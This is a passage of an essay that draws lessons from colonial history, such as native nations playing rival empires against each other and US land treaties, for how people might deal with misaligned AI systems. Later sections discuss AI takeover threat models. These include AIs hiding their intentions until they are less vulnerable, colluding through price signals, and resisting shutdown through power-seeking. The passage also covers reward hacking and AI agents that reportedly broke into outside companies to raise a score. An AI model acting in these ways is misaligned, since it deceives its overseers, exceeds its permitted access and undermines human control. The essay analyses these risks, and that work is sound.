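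When the second empire leaves, the first gets 100 with or without an ally, so the value of the alliance falls from 40 to zero. The form of payment therefore matters a great deal. Blankets and gunpowder arrive during the rivalry, but a promise to respect the nation's land has to hold after the rivalry ends, when the empire no longer needs the nation's help.

### After France left

British troops took Montreal in 1760, and in the peace of 1763 France gave up Canada and its claims around the Great Lakes. The British, deep in debt, cut their presents to native nations almost at once. *Sir William Johnson's Reliance on the Six Nations* recounts that even nations that had helped the British against France stopped receiving any. Johnson, who managed relations with the northern nations, tried to warn the commander in chief, Jeffery Amherst, of the danger, but Amherst had decided to rely on power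 rather than friendship. The British built new forts in the west, and a rumour spread that the English planned to destroy the native peoples.

In 1761 the fur trader Alexander Henry found that the new British rulers were unwelcome. On his way west, native people greeted his French-Canadian crew warmly but warned him that he would lose his scalp. Laird describes how Henry dressed as a Canadian, smeared his face with dirt and grease, and paddled the rest of the way.

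War began in May 1763. Native forces took eight British forts, and the Odawa leader Pontiac besieged Detroit for almost six months, hoping the French king would send help. In October a French commander in the Illinois country wrote to him that France and Britain were at peace and urged him to stop, and Pontiac lifted the siege.

The nations involved won concessions even without a rival empire behind them. Britain restored presents and trade, replaced Amherst, and forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. The burden of fighting the nations had partly replaced the French threat as a restraint on Britain. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White interprets these concessions as a British attempt to take over the role of the French governors, who had kept their alliances around the Great Lakes by giving gifts and settling disputes rather than by issuing orders.

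The boundary did not hold settlers back for long. Britain sent too few troops to enforce it, and one native leader had already predicted that white people would "forget their agreements for the sake of our Lands". *Iroquoia* traces the population growth behind this. New York had about 20,000 colonists in 1700, 65,000 in 1740 and 160,000 in 1770. The population more than tripled in the first forty years, when play-off politics worked best. France had limited what British governors dared to do, but it had not slowed the growth of the settlements.

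When the colonies rebelled in 1775, the Haudenosaunee again lived between two hostile powers. This time neither side would let them stay neutral, and the confederacy split. Most of its fighting men joined the British, while most of the Oneida and Tuscarora joined the Americans. In 1779 George Washington ordered an army to invade the Haudenosaunee heartland, which was not to be "merely overrun, but destroyed". American troops burned dozens of towns and their crops just before a hard winter. War between rival powers could therefore be far worse for the people between them than an uneasy peace.

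### The last rival leaves

Britain gave the United States everything south of the Great Lakes in 1783, and the peace treaty did not mention the nations who lived there. For a while Britain kept several forts on American soil and supplied native peoples from them. A confederacy of nations from the Ohio country destroyed an American army in 1791. Three years later a second American army defeated them at Fallen Timbers. When the warriors ran to a nearby British fort, the garrison shut the gates, because its commander did not want to start a war with the United States.

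The War of 1812 revived the alliance. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh fought for Britain, hoping to stop American expansion, and died in battle in October 1813 after the British troops beside him gave way. At the peace talks in Ghent the next summer, British negotiators demanded a permanent native territory between the United States and Canada. The Americans refused, and Britain, tired of war, settled for a clause requiring the United States to restore the land that native nations had held in 1811, which it never did.

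Britain kept giving presents to native peoples near the Canadian border for some years after 1815, but it did not fight the United States on their behalf again. Spain gave up Florida a few years later. Native nations east of the Mississippi now faced a single power, and in 1830 Congress authorised the president to move them west of the river. Further north, fur traders lost their choice of buyers when the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main competitor in 1821. Carlos and Lewis describe the company as the only large buyer until the late 1840s.

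### Rivalry or native strength?

The best-known general account of this change is *From Borderlands to Borders* (1999), by the historians Adelman and Aron. They use "borderlands" for regions that several colonial powers contested. They argue that in the Great Lakes, the lower Missouri valley and the Rio Grande region, competition between Britain, France and Spain let native peoples turn the colonisers away from their original plans and deal with them on more equal terms. Independent nation-states then replaced the empires and agreed on fixed borders, which turned the borderlands into "bordered lands" whose people each lived under a single state.

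The sequence fits 1763 and 1815 well, but it attributes native independence to what Europeans were doing. Hämäläinen and Truett (2011), in *On Borderlands*, object that such accounts make borderlands a product of European failure and leave native peoples to react. They want historians to ask how native power created these conditions. They also warn that scholars who looked for cooperation overlooked much of the violence, and that White's readers applied his idea of a middle ground to places it did not fit.

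The Comanche fit Adelman and Aron's argument least well. France gave up Louisiana in the 1760s, which left Spain as the only empire near the southern plains. According to Hämäläinen's book on the Comanche, their power kept growing for decades. They raided Spanish and later Mexican settlements, controlled a trade in horses, and received presents from governors who could not defeat them. Their power collapsed only in the second half of the nineteenth century, as the bison disappeared and the United States army moved in.

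A people could therefore stay independent if they could make conquest expensive enough on their own, or if a rival empire might help them do so. The Comanche managed it on their own, but they were an exception in North America. Rivalry did protect most nations there, but they lost their bargaining power soon after one empire won.

### Two kingdoms that stayed independent

Siam, now Thailand, lay between French Indochina and the British territories of Burma and Malaya. In July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and France demanded the land east of the Mekong, which is most of modern Laos. King Chulalongkorn hoped for British help, but Britain advised him to give way, and he did.

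Britain and France did not want their empires to meet. In January 1896 they declared that neither would send troops into the valley of the Chao Phraya, Siam's central river, without the other's consent, or seek exclusive privileges there. Siam was not a party to the declaration. By making these promises, Britain and France avoided pre-emptive conquest, in which each empire invades only for fear that the other will. An explicit agreement between colonial powers could therefore protect a people as well as divide it, although the powers made this one for their own convenience.

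The protection covered only the core of the kingdom. Siam ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, including the provinces around Angkor, and gave up four Malay states to Britain in 1909. By some counts it lost nearly half of the territory it had claimed, much of it belonging to tributary rulers whom Bangkok controlled loosely. Britain and France were settling their worldwide quarrels in these years, so Siam had less to gain from their rivalry. Chulalongkorn also worked to make his country harder to take by building a central administration and hiring advisers from several nations, with a Belgian lawyer as their chief, so that no single power could dominate his government.

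Ethiopia used the competition to get weapons from Europeans who distrusted each other. In 1887, when Menelik II was still a regional king, the French poet Arthur Rimbaud brought him some 2,000 old rifles. Italy also armed him, hoping to use him against the emperor of the day. After Menelik became emperor in 1889 and fell out with Italy, French traders continued to supply him through Djibouti, and Russia, which had no colonies nearby, sent weapons and advisers. At Adwa in 1896, around 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, defeated an Italian army of fewer than 20,000.

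Menelik used the rivalry between European powers to get rifles, which the sellers could not take back if they changed sides. Ethiopian troops used some of Italy's own rifles against it at Adwa. Much of what the Haudenosaunee had gained from imperial rivalry was yearly presents and promises about land, which the empires could later withdraw.

Ethiopia's security depended partly on relations among European governments. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed on their respective interests in the country, while promising to respect its independence. In 1935 Italy invaded again. Britain and France wanted Italian help against Germany, and for months before the invasion they had refused to license arms exports to either side. This hurt only Ethiopia, because Italy had its own arms factories. Italy occupied Ethiopia from 1936 until British and Ethiopian forces drove it out in 1941.

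### Did choosing the right ally matter?

A commenter, apparently Jacob Cannell, objected to Ruthenis's story of a tribe caught between two industrial nations. He argued that colonisers hardly cooperated and that a native people's choice of ally affected how it fared.

How much the empires cooperated depended on the place and date. France and Britain fought four wars in North America between 1689 and 1763, and native nations had real choices throughout. In Africa after 1884, European governments often made deals with one another and honoured most of them, which restrained their competition. Samori Touré, who built a large state in West Africa, sought British protection against France, but Britain had already accepted French claims to the area and turned him down. The French captured him in 1898.

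Ruthenis's story has an almost exact match in southern Africa. In 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, granted mining rights that passed to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company. He regretted it, and in 1891 he granted land rights to a German businessman, Eduard Lippert, hoping to set him against Rhodes. Lippert had already secretly agreed to sell the grant to Rhodes's company, which conquered the kingdom in 1893. The competitors could talk to each other without Lobengula knowing, which is what Ruthenis says will happen.

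Some rulers narrowed the communication gap that Ruthenis describes. Another commenter suggested that leaders who study abroad may build the connections that the tribe's negotiator lacks. Siam's foreign advisers served a similar purpose, and Menelik knew a good deal about which European governments disliked Italy.

Cannell's contrast between the Cherokee and the less fortunate Pequot and Susquehannock is weaker evidence about the choice of ally than it looks. The Pequot lived on the New England coast, and English colonists and their native allies destroyed them as a power in 1637. The Cherokee were far more numerous and lived in the southern mountains, where few settlers arrived until the mid-1700s. Their numbers and location may explain the contrast better than their diplomacy does. In 1814 hundreds of Cherokee fought on the winning side, beside Andrew Jackson's army, against a hostile faction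 of the Creek nation. As president, Jackson signed the removal law of 1830. American soldiers drove the Cherokee west in 1838, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people are thought to have died.

Cannell is right that rivalry between colonisers changed outcomes. Ruthenis had asked how often the colonised ended up better off. The Haudenosaunee benefited for about sixty years, which mattered because two or three generations lived in their own towns under their own leaders. Siam and Ethiopia did better. Both had large populations under one ruler and could use the time this rivalry gave them to buy weapons or strengthen the state.

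### What protection required

Native peoples could successfully play rival empires against each other when the empires were closely matched, when native support could decide which empire won, and when both empires expected the rivalry to continue. Suppose the stronger side nearly always wins a war. If two empires each have a strength of 10, a native nation with a strength of 3 can decide the outcome by joining one of them. If their strengths are 15 and 5, the stronger empire nearly always wins whichever side the nation joins, so it has little reason to make concessions for the nation's help.

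People could start from a better position with rival AIs than any native nation had with rival empires. Companies and governments decide how much computing power each AI gets and can retrain or shut down a system they distrust, whereas no Haudenosaunee leader could decide how many soldiers the king of France recruited. An AI that people favoured could gain a large advantage over its competitors. People can offer electricity, chips, access to factories and legal permission to act, and ask for evidence against other AIs in return.

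Ruthenis describes and rejects a plan of this kind, in which developers would set AIs to supervise one another and arrange the rewards so that an AI gains more by betraying another AI than by betraying people. Ruthenis expects the plan to fail for the same reason as the tribe's scheme, because the AIs could communicate with one another far better than with people. Ruthenis also remarks that an AI negotiating with others over the future of the galaxy will not care much about a small reward from its supervisor. But people can provide a reward immediately, such as computing time, while an AI that turns them down for a share of the galaxy is relying on its rivals to keep their promises after they have won. Ruthenis's objection is strong if AIs can make binding promises to each other, but if they cannot, an AI may prefer a small certain reward to a huge doubtful one.

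The balance between AIs may also be hard to keep. Britain and France fought for generations, and neither could defeat the other quickly. If attacks by AIs take days and leads last months, one AI could win before people had decided which to support, and they would go straight to the position of the Great Lakes nations after 1763. AIs could also end their rivalry by merging, which Britain and France could not do.

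People would be less able to tip the balance as AIs learned to run factories and power plants for themselves. In the example, if people's help raises an AI's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.52 instead of 0.7, the midpoint of the bargain moves from 50 to 52 and the most each AI should offer for that help falls from 40 to 4. People would also be bargaining as rivals. American and Chinese leaders, or two competing companies, might each back an AI against the other's, as French and English parties did among the Onondaga, and accept terms that neither would accept if they acted together.

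This suggests using leverage early and choosing carefully what to ask for in return. An AI's promise to leave people alone resembles Britain's promises to its native allies, because people would need it most when they had least to offer in return. Knowledge that people can keep and use without the AI's continued goodwill is closer to Menelik's rifles. The most valuable thing an AI could supply is a way to align other AIs, but Ruthenis points out that a misaligned AI could hand over a convincing fake. Menelik could test a rifle by firing it, and people would likewise have to concentrate on help they can check, such as a security flaw that engineers can reproduce, or a rival AI's hidden messages along with the key to decode them.

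## What colonisers needed from native peoples

Native peoples could sometimes bargain with an outside power that had no rival nearby if it wanted something only they could supply. After 1670 the Hudson's Bay Company built a few posts on the shore of Hudson Bay and waited for furs to arrive. Native people did all the trapping, as Carlos and Lewis write in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, and for most of the 1730s they brought about 31,000 beaver skins a year to York Factory alone. The company's few employees could not have caught anywhere near that many. The company had little use for the land itself and a strong interest in leaving the hunters on it.

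The arrangement depended on the supply of beaver and on nobody wanting the land for anything else. The overhunting that Carlos and Lewis describe cut Fort Albany's trade from nearly 23,000 skins a year in 1748 and 1749 to 3,600 in 1770. In 1870 Canada took over the company's territory, meaning to fill the southern part with settlers who would grow wheat and did not need trappers. Over the next few decades, the Canadian government made treaties that moved many of the nations there onto reserves.

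### Labour and land

Colonisers who wanted labour also had a reason to keep native people alive, but they could often force them to work. In the 1570s the Spanish viceroy of Peru ordered the provinces around the silver mines of Potosí to send about a seventh of their adult men to work there each year, and the system lasted into the nineteenth century. Colonial governments in Africa later demanded taxes in cash, which many men could earn only on European farms or in mines. In the Congo, King Leopold's agents took hostages and killed villagers to make the rest collect rubber.

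All these rulers depended heavily on the people they ruled and treated them terribly. Being needed gave native people bargaining power only where they could refuse to trade or work. A hunter near Hudson Bay could keep his furs or take them to the French. A man from the Andes could run away from the mines, and many did, but his village still owed the labour.

In a settler colony the founders want the land for their own people more than they want the inhabitants' labour. The historian Patrick Wolfe (2013) explains in *The Settler Complex* that colonists usually tried at first to make native people work for them, but soon gave up in most industries. Andean mining and the Australian cattle industry were among the exceptions. Native workers could escape easily because their own people lived all around them, and many died of diseases the newcomers had brought. It also made little political sense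 for settlers to rely on a population they were trying to get rid of.

Settlers who could not get native people to work for them called them lazy and unreliable. Wolfe points out that this supposed defect disappeared once native people were moved elsewhere. Colonists in Fiji brought in South Asian labourers to replace native workers, while planters in Queensland shipped in Fijians to avoid depending on Aboriginal people. The founder of New Orleans wanted to exchange local native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean, because neither group could easily run away in a strange country.

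Settlers brought their workers with them, as slaves, convicts or indentured servants, and native people became an obstacle. Wolfe calls the resulting policy elimination. The term covers killing, removal and assimilation, in which a government breaks up native communities and absorbs their members. He contrasts native peoples with enslaved Africans in the American South. Slaveholders treated the people they enslaved as valuable property, and the enslaved population kept growing after imports stopped in 1808. In the same decades the United States uprooted some 70,000 people from five southern nations to make room for cotton grown by enslaved people.

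Some of the history doesn't fit Wolfe's contrast neatly. White South Africans wanted both African land and African labour, and a 1913 law reserved only about 7 percent of the country for African ownership, which pushed many Africans to work on white farms and in the mines. The plains south of Hudson Bay changed from one kind of colony to another within a generation. Still, what colonisers wanted predicts a good deal about how they behaved.

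| What colonisers mainly wanted | How native people could refuse | Common result |
|---|---|---|
| Goods, as around Hudson Bay | Stop selling, or sell to someone else | Trade, with native self-government |
| Labour or taxes, as in Peru and the Congo | Run away, work slowly, rebel | Survival under foreign rule, often with forced labour |
| Land, as in the eastern United States | Refuse to sell, and fight | Removal, confinement or assimilation |

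### Raid or trade

Even settlers who had no use for native people's work preferred to get land without a war. *Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), treats each dispute over land on the American frontier as a choice between fighting and negotiating, like the choice rival empires face in Fearon's account. According to The American Conservative's summary of the theory, *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, violence becomes more likely if one side stands to lose less by fighting, perhaps because it has better weapons.

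Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to settlers and 80 to the nation that owns it. Each side has a half chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 20. Negotiating costs the settlers 10. The settlers expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, and a treaty at price M gives them 100 − 10 − M, so they will pay up to 60. The nation expects 40 − 20 = 20 from a war, so it will sell for anything above 20. Both sides therefore prefer a treaty at any price between 20 and 60 to a war.

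If the government sends an army, the settlers' side wins nine times in ten, and the war costs the settlers only 5 because taxpayers bear the rest. The settlers expect 85 from fighting and will pay no more than 5 for the land. If the native nation knows how poor its chances are, it may have to accept that price. If it still thinks it has an even chance, perhaps because it won the last war, it wants at least 20, and the two sides fight. If the war costs settlers and taxpayers 40 in all, it is worth 50 to them together, and they would have done better to buy the land at any price up to 40. The settlers lobby for the army anyway because taxpayers bear most of the cost.

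Anderson and McChesney add that a standing army creates "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an essay very hostile to the federal government, repeats the line. Officers needed battles to win promotion. Settlers who had to do their own fighting, or rely on a local militia, had more reason to negotiate.

Their main evidence is a count of treaties and battles. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties between 1840 and 1870. After the Civil War enlarged the army, fighting became far more frequent and the government stopped making treaties. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the mostly peaceful period closer to 1830. By the twentieth century the United States had paid about $800 million for native land,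 or about 42 cents an acre across the 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous states.

The count's biggest weakness is that it treats every treaty as a trade. In 1835 a small faction of the Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's eastern land, against the wishes of its government, and soldiers later enforced it by driving the whole nation west. The count includes this treaty as a trade. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied treaty terms and concluded that the US government used its superior military strength to push down the price of land.

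*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models land purchases in which settlers first choose how much violence to use, including threats and settlement that drives away game and spreads disease. The native people then choose how strongly to resist. Next, the settlers make an offer, and the two sides go to war if the native people reject it. The settlers use violence to buy land more cheaply, even when no war follows. They use more of it when the native people find it harder to resist, and when the native people are more attached to the land and would otherwise demand a higher price.

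Another problem is that after Congress stopped making treaties in 1871, the government went on acquiring land through "agreements" that both houses approved, so part of the fall in the number of treaties is only a change of name. The army shrank by half between 1867 and 1876, during some of the hardest fighting on the plains, though it stayed larger than before the Civil War. Wars also helped to create the army. Windisch (2018), a doctoral study, argues that the US defeat in the Ohio country in 1791 persuaded Americans who had feared a standing army that they needed one.

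Settlers without an army also fought native peoples. The army fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes with native peoples, and Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, notes that civilian volunteers and state units fought countless more. In the 1850s California paid volunteer companies to hunt native people. That fits the theory's more general claim, because public money funded the volunteers, but it suggests that the subsidy mattered more than having a professional army.

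The Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold land to the United States and went to war with it within eleven years. In 1851 they sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre. The government did not pay what it had promised, settlers moved in, and in 1862 the crops failed and the Santee went to war. They lost within weeks, and the army hanged 38 of them in the largest mass execution in American history. Anderson and McChesney's theory explains why the two sides made a deal in 1851, but it explains less about what a deal is worth when one party can stop paying.

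### Why native nations still hold land

The United States did not take all native land. Tribal governments still have authority over land on 325 reservations, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, offers three explanations: settlers developed moral qualms, taking the remaining land would not have been worthwhile, and other groups feared that they might be next.

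Moral qualms had some effect on how colonisers treated native peoples. General Sherman ordered the army to fight hostile nations until "they are obliterated or beg for mercy", according to Macmillan's *Changing Federal Policy toward Indians*. But in 1879 Chief Joseph pleaded with Congress to let the Nez Perce go home from exile, and the survivors eventually returned to the north-west under armed escort, though Joseph himself never got his valley back. Sympathy protected native people's land less than it protected their lives. Many reformers who considered themselves friends of native people supported the Dawes Act of 1887, which split communal land into private plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. Native nations' holdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to 48 million in 1934.

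Native nations made some of their gains on the plains because fighting them took money and lives. In 1868, after two years of fighting the Lakota and their allies, the United States gave up its forts on the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields. It promised the Lakota a reservation that included the Black Hills. According to Macmillan's *Indian Wars and the Collapse of Comanchería*, Ulysses Grant, who became president the next year, preferred reservations to a long war because he was reluctant to spend more money and lives. Then prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, and in 1877 the government took them. Reluctance to fight protected land only until the land became valuable enough. Today no native nation could inflict heavy losses on the army, so the damage Alexander mentions would have to come from lawsuits, delay and embarrassment.

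He admits that the fear of being next did little to protect native peoples in 1850. It did little in 1903 either, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could break a treaty with a native nation. White landowners did not fear for their own titles, because the ruling covered only native nations. In the 1950s Congress ended federal recognition of more than a hundred tribes, while the civil rights movement was winning support for equal treatment. Wolfe explains that the movement was an awkward ally because Black Americans were demanding the same treatment as white people, which for native nations meant assimilation. A coalition for equal rights protects native people as citizens, but reservations are a right that other citizens do not have.

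Later decades offer more support for Alexander's idea. Native activists won the reversal of the 1950s policy with help from outside supporters, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still existed because Congress had never clearly abolished it. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, activists who make resistance easier reduce settlers' violence and raise the price settlers pay. Their example is the military veterans who joined the Standing Rock Sioux in protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, though the company still finished the pipeline.

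Alexander then asks whether the same three things would save people from misaligned AIs. He does not know whether AIs would have qualms. People's ability to do damage would start high and decline, until AIs had a larger advantage over people than Europeans ever had over native Americans. He calls coalitions the wild card. Some AIs might value people a little and speak up for them, but people may differ so obviously from AIs that the AIs could agree to exclude them without any AI fearing it would be next.

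### What AIs need from people

At the end of 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research there. They still depend on people to operate the factories that make their chips, build and repair the data centres, and run the power stations and grids. AIs also have no legal standing, so they cannot own a building or sign a contract except through a person or a company.

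In his interview with Patel, Shulman said that this makes misaligned AIs most vulnerable early on, when they run on large server farms that governments can find and destroy. He therefore expected such AIs to hide their intentions and let people go on building everything the AIs needed. Patel said that conquest differs because an invader who wants to profit from a country usually wants its population, and an AI may not. Shulman added that an AI may care little about losing individual copies of itself. It would then resemble the settlers who left the fighting to the army, because it would lose nothing it valued.

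Settlers could do without native labour because they brought other workers. AIs can copy themselves, and the copies can already do much office work. Robots could eventually do the rest. Until then, people are in something like the position of the native trappers, but a weaker one, because a company on Hudson Bay needed thousands of hunters and an AI without legal standing needs only one person willing to sign for it.

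David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the danger would remain even if every AI faithfully served its operator. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Once machines do the work, he argues, a state that educates its people and shares power with them will gain nothing from doing so and may fall behind a state that does not.

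The mines at Potosí are a counterexample to Duvenaud's claim that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," since the miners' lives were terrible even though the Spanish needed them badly. His argument is better without that line. Western governments needed educated, willing workers, and those workers could strike, vote or leave, which put them closer to the hunter's situation than the miner's. People could lose this bargaining power well before AIs stopped needing them, if employers or governments found ways to force them to work.

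Economists usually answer the fear that people will have nothing to sell by pointing out that an AI can gain from hiring people even if it is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or make 50 repairs, while a person can produce 1 design or make 5 repairs. The AI gives up two designs for every repair it makes. If it pays the person one design per repair, it gets five repairs for 5 designs instead of giving up 10, and the person earns 5 designs instead of producing 1. Duvenaud accepts this but replies that hiring people has costs of its own, because they are slow and unreliable. In the example, the trade leaves the two sides better off by 9 designs in total for each hour the person works. The AI can produce 9 designs in under five and a half minutes, so if supervising the person for that hour takes it longer, no wage benefits both sides.

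The example also leaves out theft. It compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and settlers rarely left a neighbour alone if they wanted the neighbour's land. People use land, energy and materials that an AI might want for something else. If these are worth much more to the AI than the repairs people do, the gains from trade will not be enough to protect people.

### Shared law and rights for AIs

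Matthew Barnett, who also argued with Kokotajlo about the conquest of Mexico, thinks the law would deal with theft. He expects many AIs with different goals to live alongside people under one legal system. A very capable AI could get rich by working, so it would have little reason to attempt a takeover that might fail. People would live on capital and pensions, much as in Hanson's comparison with retirement. AIs would want their own property to be secure, and because each would eventually become obsolete, they would not want to set a precedent for robbing the old and weak. Barnett notes that younger people do not seize the savings of retired people, who are physically defenceless.

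A critic replied that when human groups with very different amounts of power have wanted the same resources, the weaker group has usually done badly, even when the stronger one was divided. American history supports the critic on a point important to Barnett. The United States became famous for secure private property while it was taking native land. The political scientist Ilia Murtazashvili describes this as selective enforcement, with the government protecting settlers' property but not that of native nations. Weakening one group's rights did not frighten investors, because everyone knew which group was affected. The comparison with pensioners has the same weakness, because young workers expect to grow old, whereas settlers did not expect to become Cherokee and AIs do not expect to become human.

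Barnett could answer that native nations were never inside the settlers' legal system on equal terms, whereas AIs would join a legal system that people wrote, and people own most of what it protects. That is a real advantage, but it may not last if AIs settle their own affairs outside that system. Alexander describes a world where all copies of one company's AI share the same values and work together like a hive. They would need no courts or elections among themselves, and they would deal with other companies' AIs by something like treaties. Kokotajlo sees only about a 5 percent chance that misaligned AIs would keep a legal order that protected people.

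Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini's co-author, and the law professor Peter Salib want to build the shared legal order deliberately. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) they argue that people and misaligned AIs would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma. People would want to switch such AIs off, the AIs would know it, and each side would do better by striking first. Promising not to switch an AI off would not help much, because the AI could not rely on the promise. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from a long series of small exchanges, and either would lose those profits by starting a conflict.

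With illustrative numbers, one side's gains look like this:

| Its choice | If the other side keeps the peace | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 6 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. With trade worth 3, peace is better for a side that expects the other to keep it. Rights therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If people's work becomes less useful and trade is worth only 1 to the AI, peace gives it 4, less than attacking would, so it attacks. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage would keep trade worthwhile even with far more capable AIs, so Duvenaud's point about the cost of hiring people matters here too.

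The Hudson Bay trade is good evidence for their proposal. Thousands of small exchanges, which either side could stop, kept the peace for generations between people who shared neither a language nor a government. The land treaties are different because in each one a nation gave up the land that made it worth bargaining with, in return for promises it would later have to get the other side to keep. Sometimes those promises were eventually enforced. In treaties of the 1850s, nations around Puget Sound kept the right to fish at their usual places alongside settlers. Washington State ignored this right for decades, but in 1974 a federal court ruled that it entitled the nations to up to half the catch. They won because, after nearly 120 years, the stronger side's courts had become willing to enforce its old promises.

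At first people would be the stronger side, and AIs would have to trust them. Alexander discusses an amnesty in which a misaligned AI that turned itself in would get a reward, such as a data centre of its own. Kokotajlo's main worry is that people would break the deal. An AI that knew the history of the Santee Sioux would have reason to worry about this too. People could make such promises more credible by passing laws in advance and letting an independent body hold the reward, but the law of 1871 and the *Lone Wolf* ruling show that a legislature can change its mind.

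Property rights for AIs would also put people at risk, because AIs could buy what people most need to keep. In the eighteenth century, private purchases of native land caused many disputes over whose law applied. The British crown ruled in 1763 that only it could buy such land, at a public meeting of the nation concerned, and chiefs from 24 nations accepted this at Niagara the next year. The rule left the nations with a single buyer, but it also stopped settlers from acquiring a territory one farm at a time. The Dawes Act later gave individual native people plots that they or their heirs could eventually sell, and a great deal of land passed to outsiders through lawful sales. A law that let AIs earn money and enforce contracts, but not buy land, power stations or chip factories, would be closer to the 1763 rule. Governments would have to watch for companies that bought these things for AIs.

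## How AI systems differ from colonial empires

Native peoples met Europeans who had already formed their goals on another continent. AI companies decide what their models learn from and which behaviour to reward. They can also test a model for months, and shut it down or delete it if the tests go badly. The Inca had no way to test Pizarro's men before they arrived and admit only those who behaved well.

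### Control over how AIs are made

This control also lets people limit what AIs can tell each other. Under Ruthenis's post about rival AIs allying against people, one commenter argued from a software engineer's perspective that companies rarely need an AI that runs all day and remembers everything. A well-designed service sends the AI a short record with fixed fields, receives an answer and erases the exchange. The AI might check five minutes of a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the strength of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. AIs that work this way would have few chances to plot together, though the commenter did not call the design foolproof.

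Many companies want less restricted AI systems. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. An AI that sets prices has to remember what competitors charged yesterday, and the competitors' AIs can read its prices too. So AIs that cannot exchange messages can still signal to each other through the prices they set.

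Rulers have sometimes chosen and trained the people who later displaced them. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and his officers raised them as cavalry loyal to him. Within six months of his death in 1249 these soldiers, the Mamluks, murdered his son and heir. Mamluk commanders ruled Egypt until 1517. A sultan could dismiss or execute a disloyal soldier but had no way to examine his intentions beforehand. AI developers are in a stronger position than the sultan was, because they can run thousands of tests and retrain a model that fails them. They lose that advantage if they hand over power before their tests are good enough, and competition between companies pushes them to do that.

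### Would AIs want enough power to matter?

Spain and Portugal sent expeditions overseas to get gold, trade and land, but it is disputed whether AIs would want anything comparable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the main reason for expecting this has a gap.

That reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer and an AI that wants to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither can succeed if people switch it off. Thorstad separates three claims that writers tend to run together:

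- Power would help AIs with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many AIs would therefore seek power.
- Many AIs would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control of their future.

Only the last claim supports the fear of a takeover, and it is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

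Defenders of the argument answer that training may leave an AI without such scruples. Developers have to reward some measurable stand-in for what they want, and AIs exploit the difference. One agent was rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests when it reached a place with plenty of keys. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to hide its goals from its developers.

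Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

An AI's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it behaves in a long task. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 could very probably have explained why breaking in is wrong. But they did it to get a better score, so the incident supports the second claim on the list much better than the third.

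Thorstad's other main target is a set of theorems that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define an AI's power in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward the AI receives in situation s, and V(s) is the most it can collect in total starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI values later rewards. E is the average over all the goals the AI might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well whatever the goal is, and an AI has more of it in situations that leave more options open.

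Suppose that a patient AI can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and that it values each state differently. Shutdown ranks first in a quarter of the possible rankings. With 99 working states and one shutdown state, it ranks first in one of every hundred. Most possible goals therefore favour staying switched on. Turner and colleagues conjectured that most goals would also lead an AI to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

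Thorstad objects that staying switched on falls far short of ruling the world. He also shows that the count can easily favour harmless behaviour instead. His example keeps three working states but replaces shutdown with twelve harmless states that the AI can never leave, such as twelve ways of counting sheep. Now 12 in 15 possible rankings of the states favour counting sheep for ever. If the theorem predicted behaviour, developers could make AIs safe by adding more such states. If a clever AI would notice that the twelve states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

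Developers also don't assign values at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he was ever close to becoming a robber. An AI's values depend on its training, which the theorems leave out.

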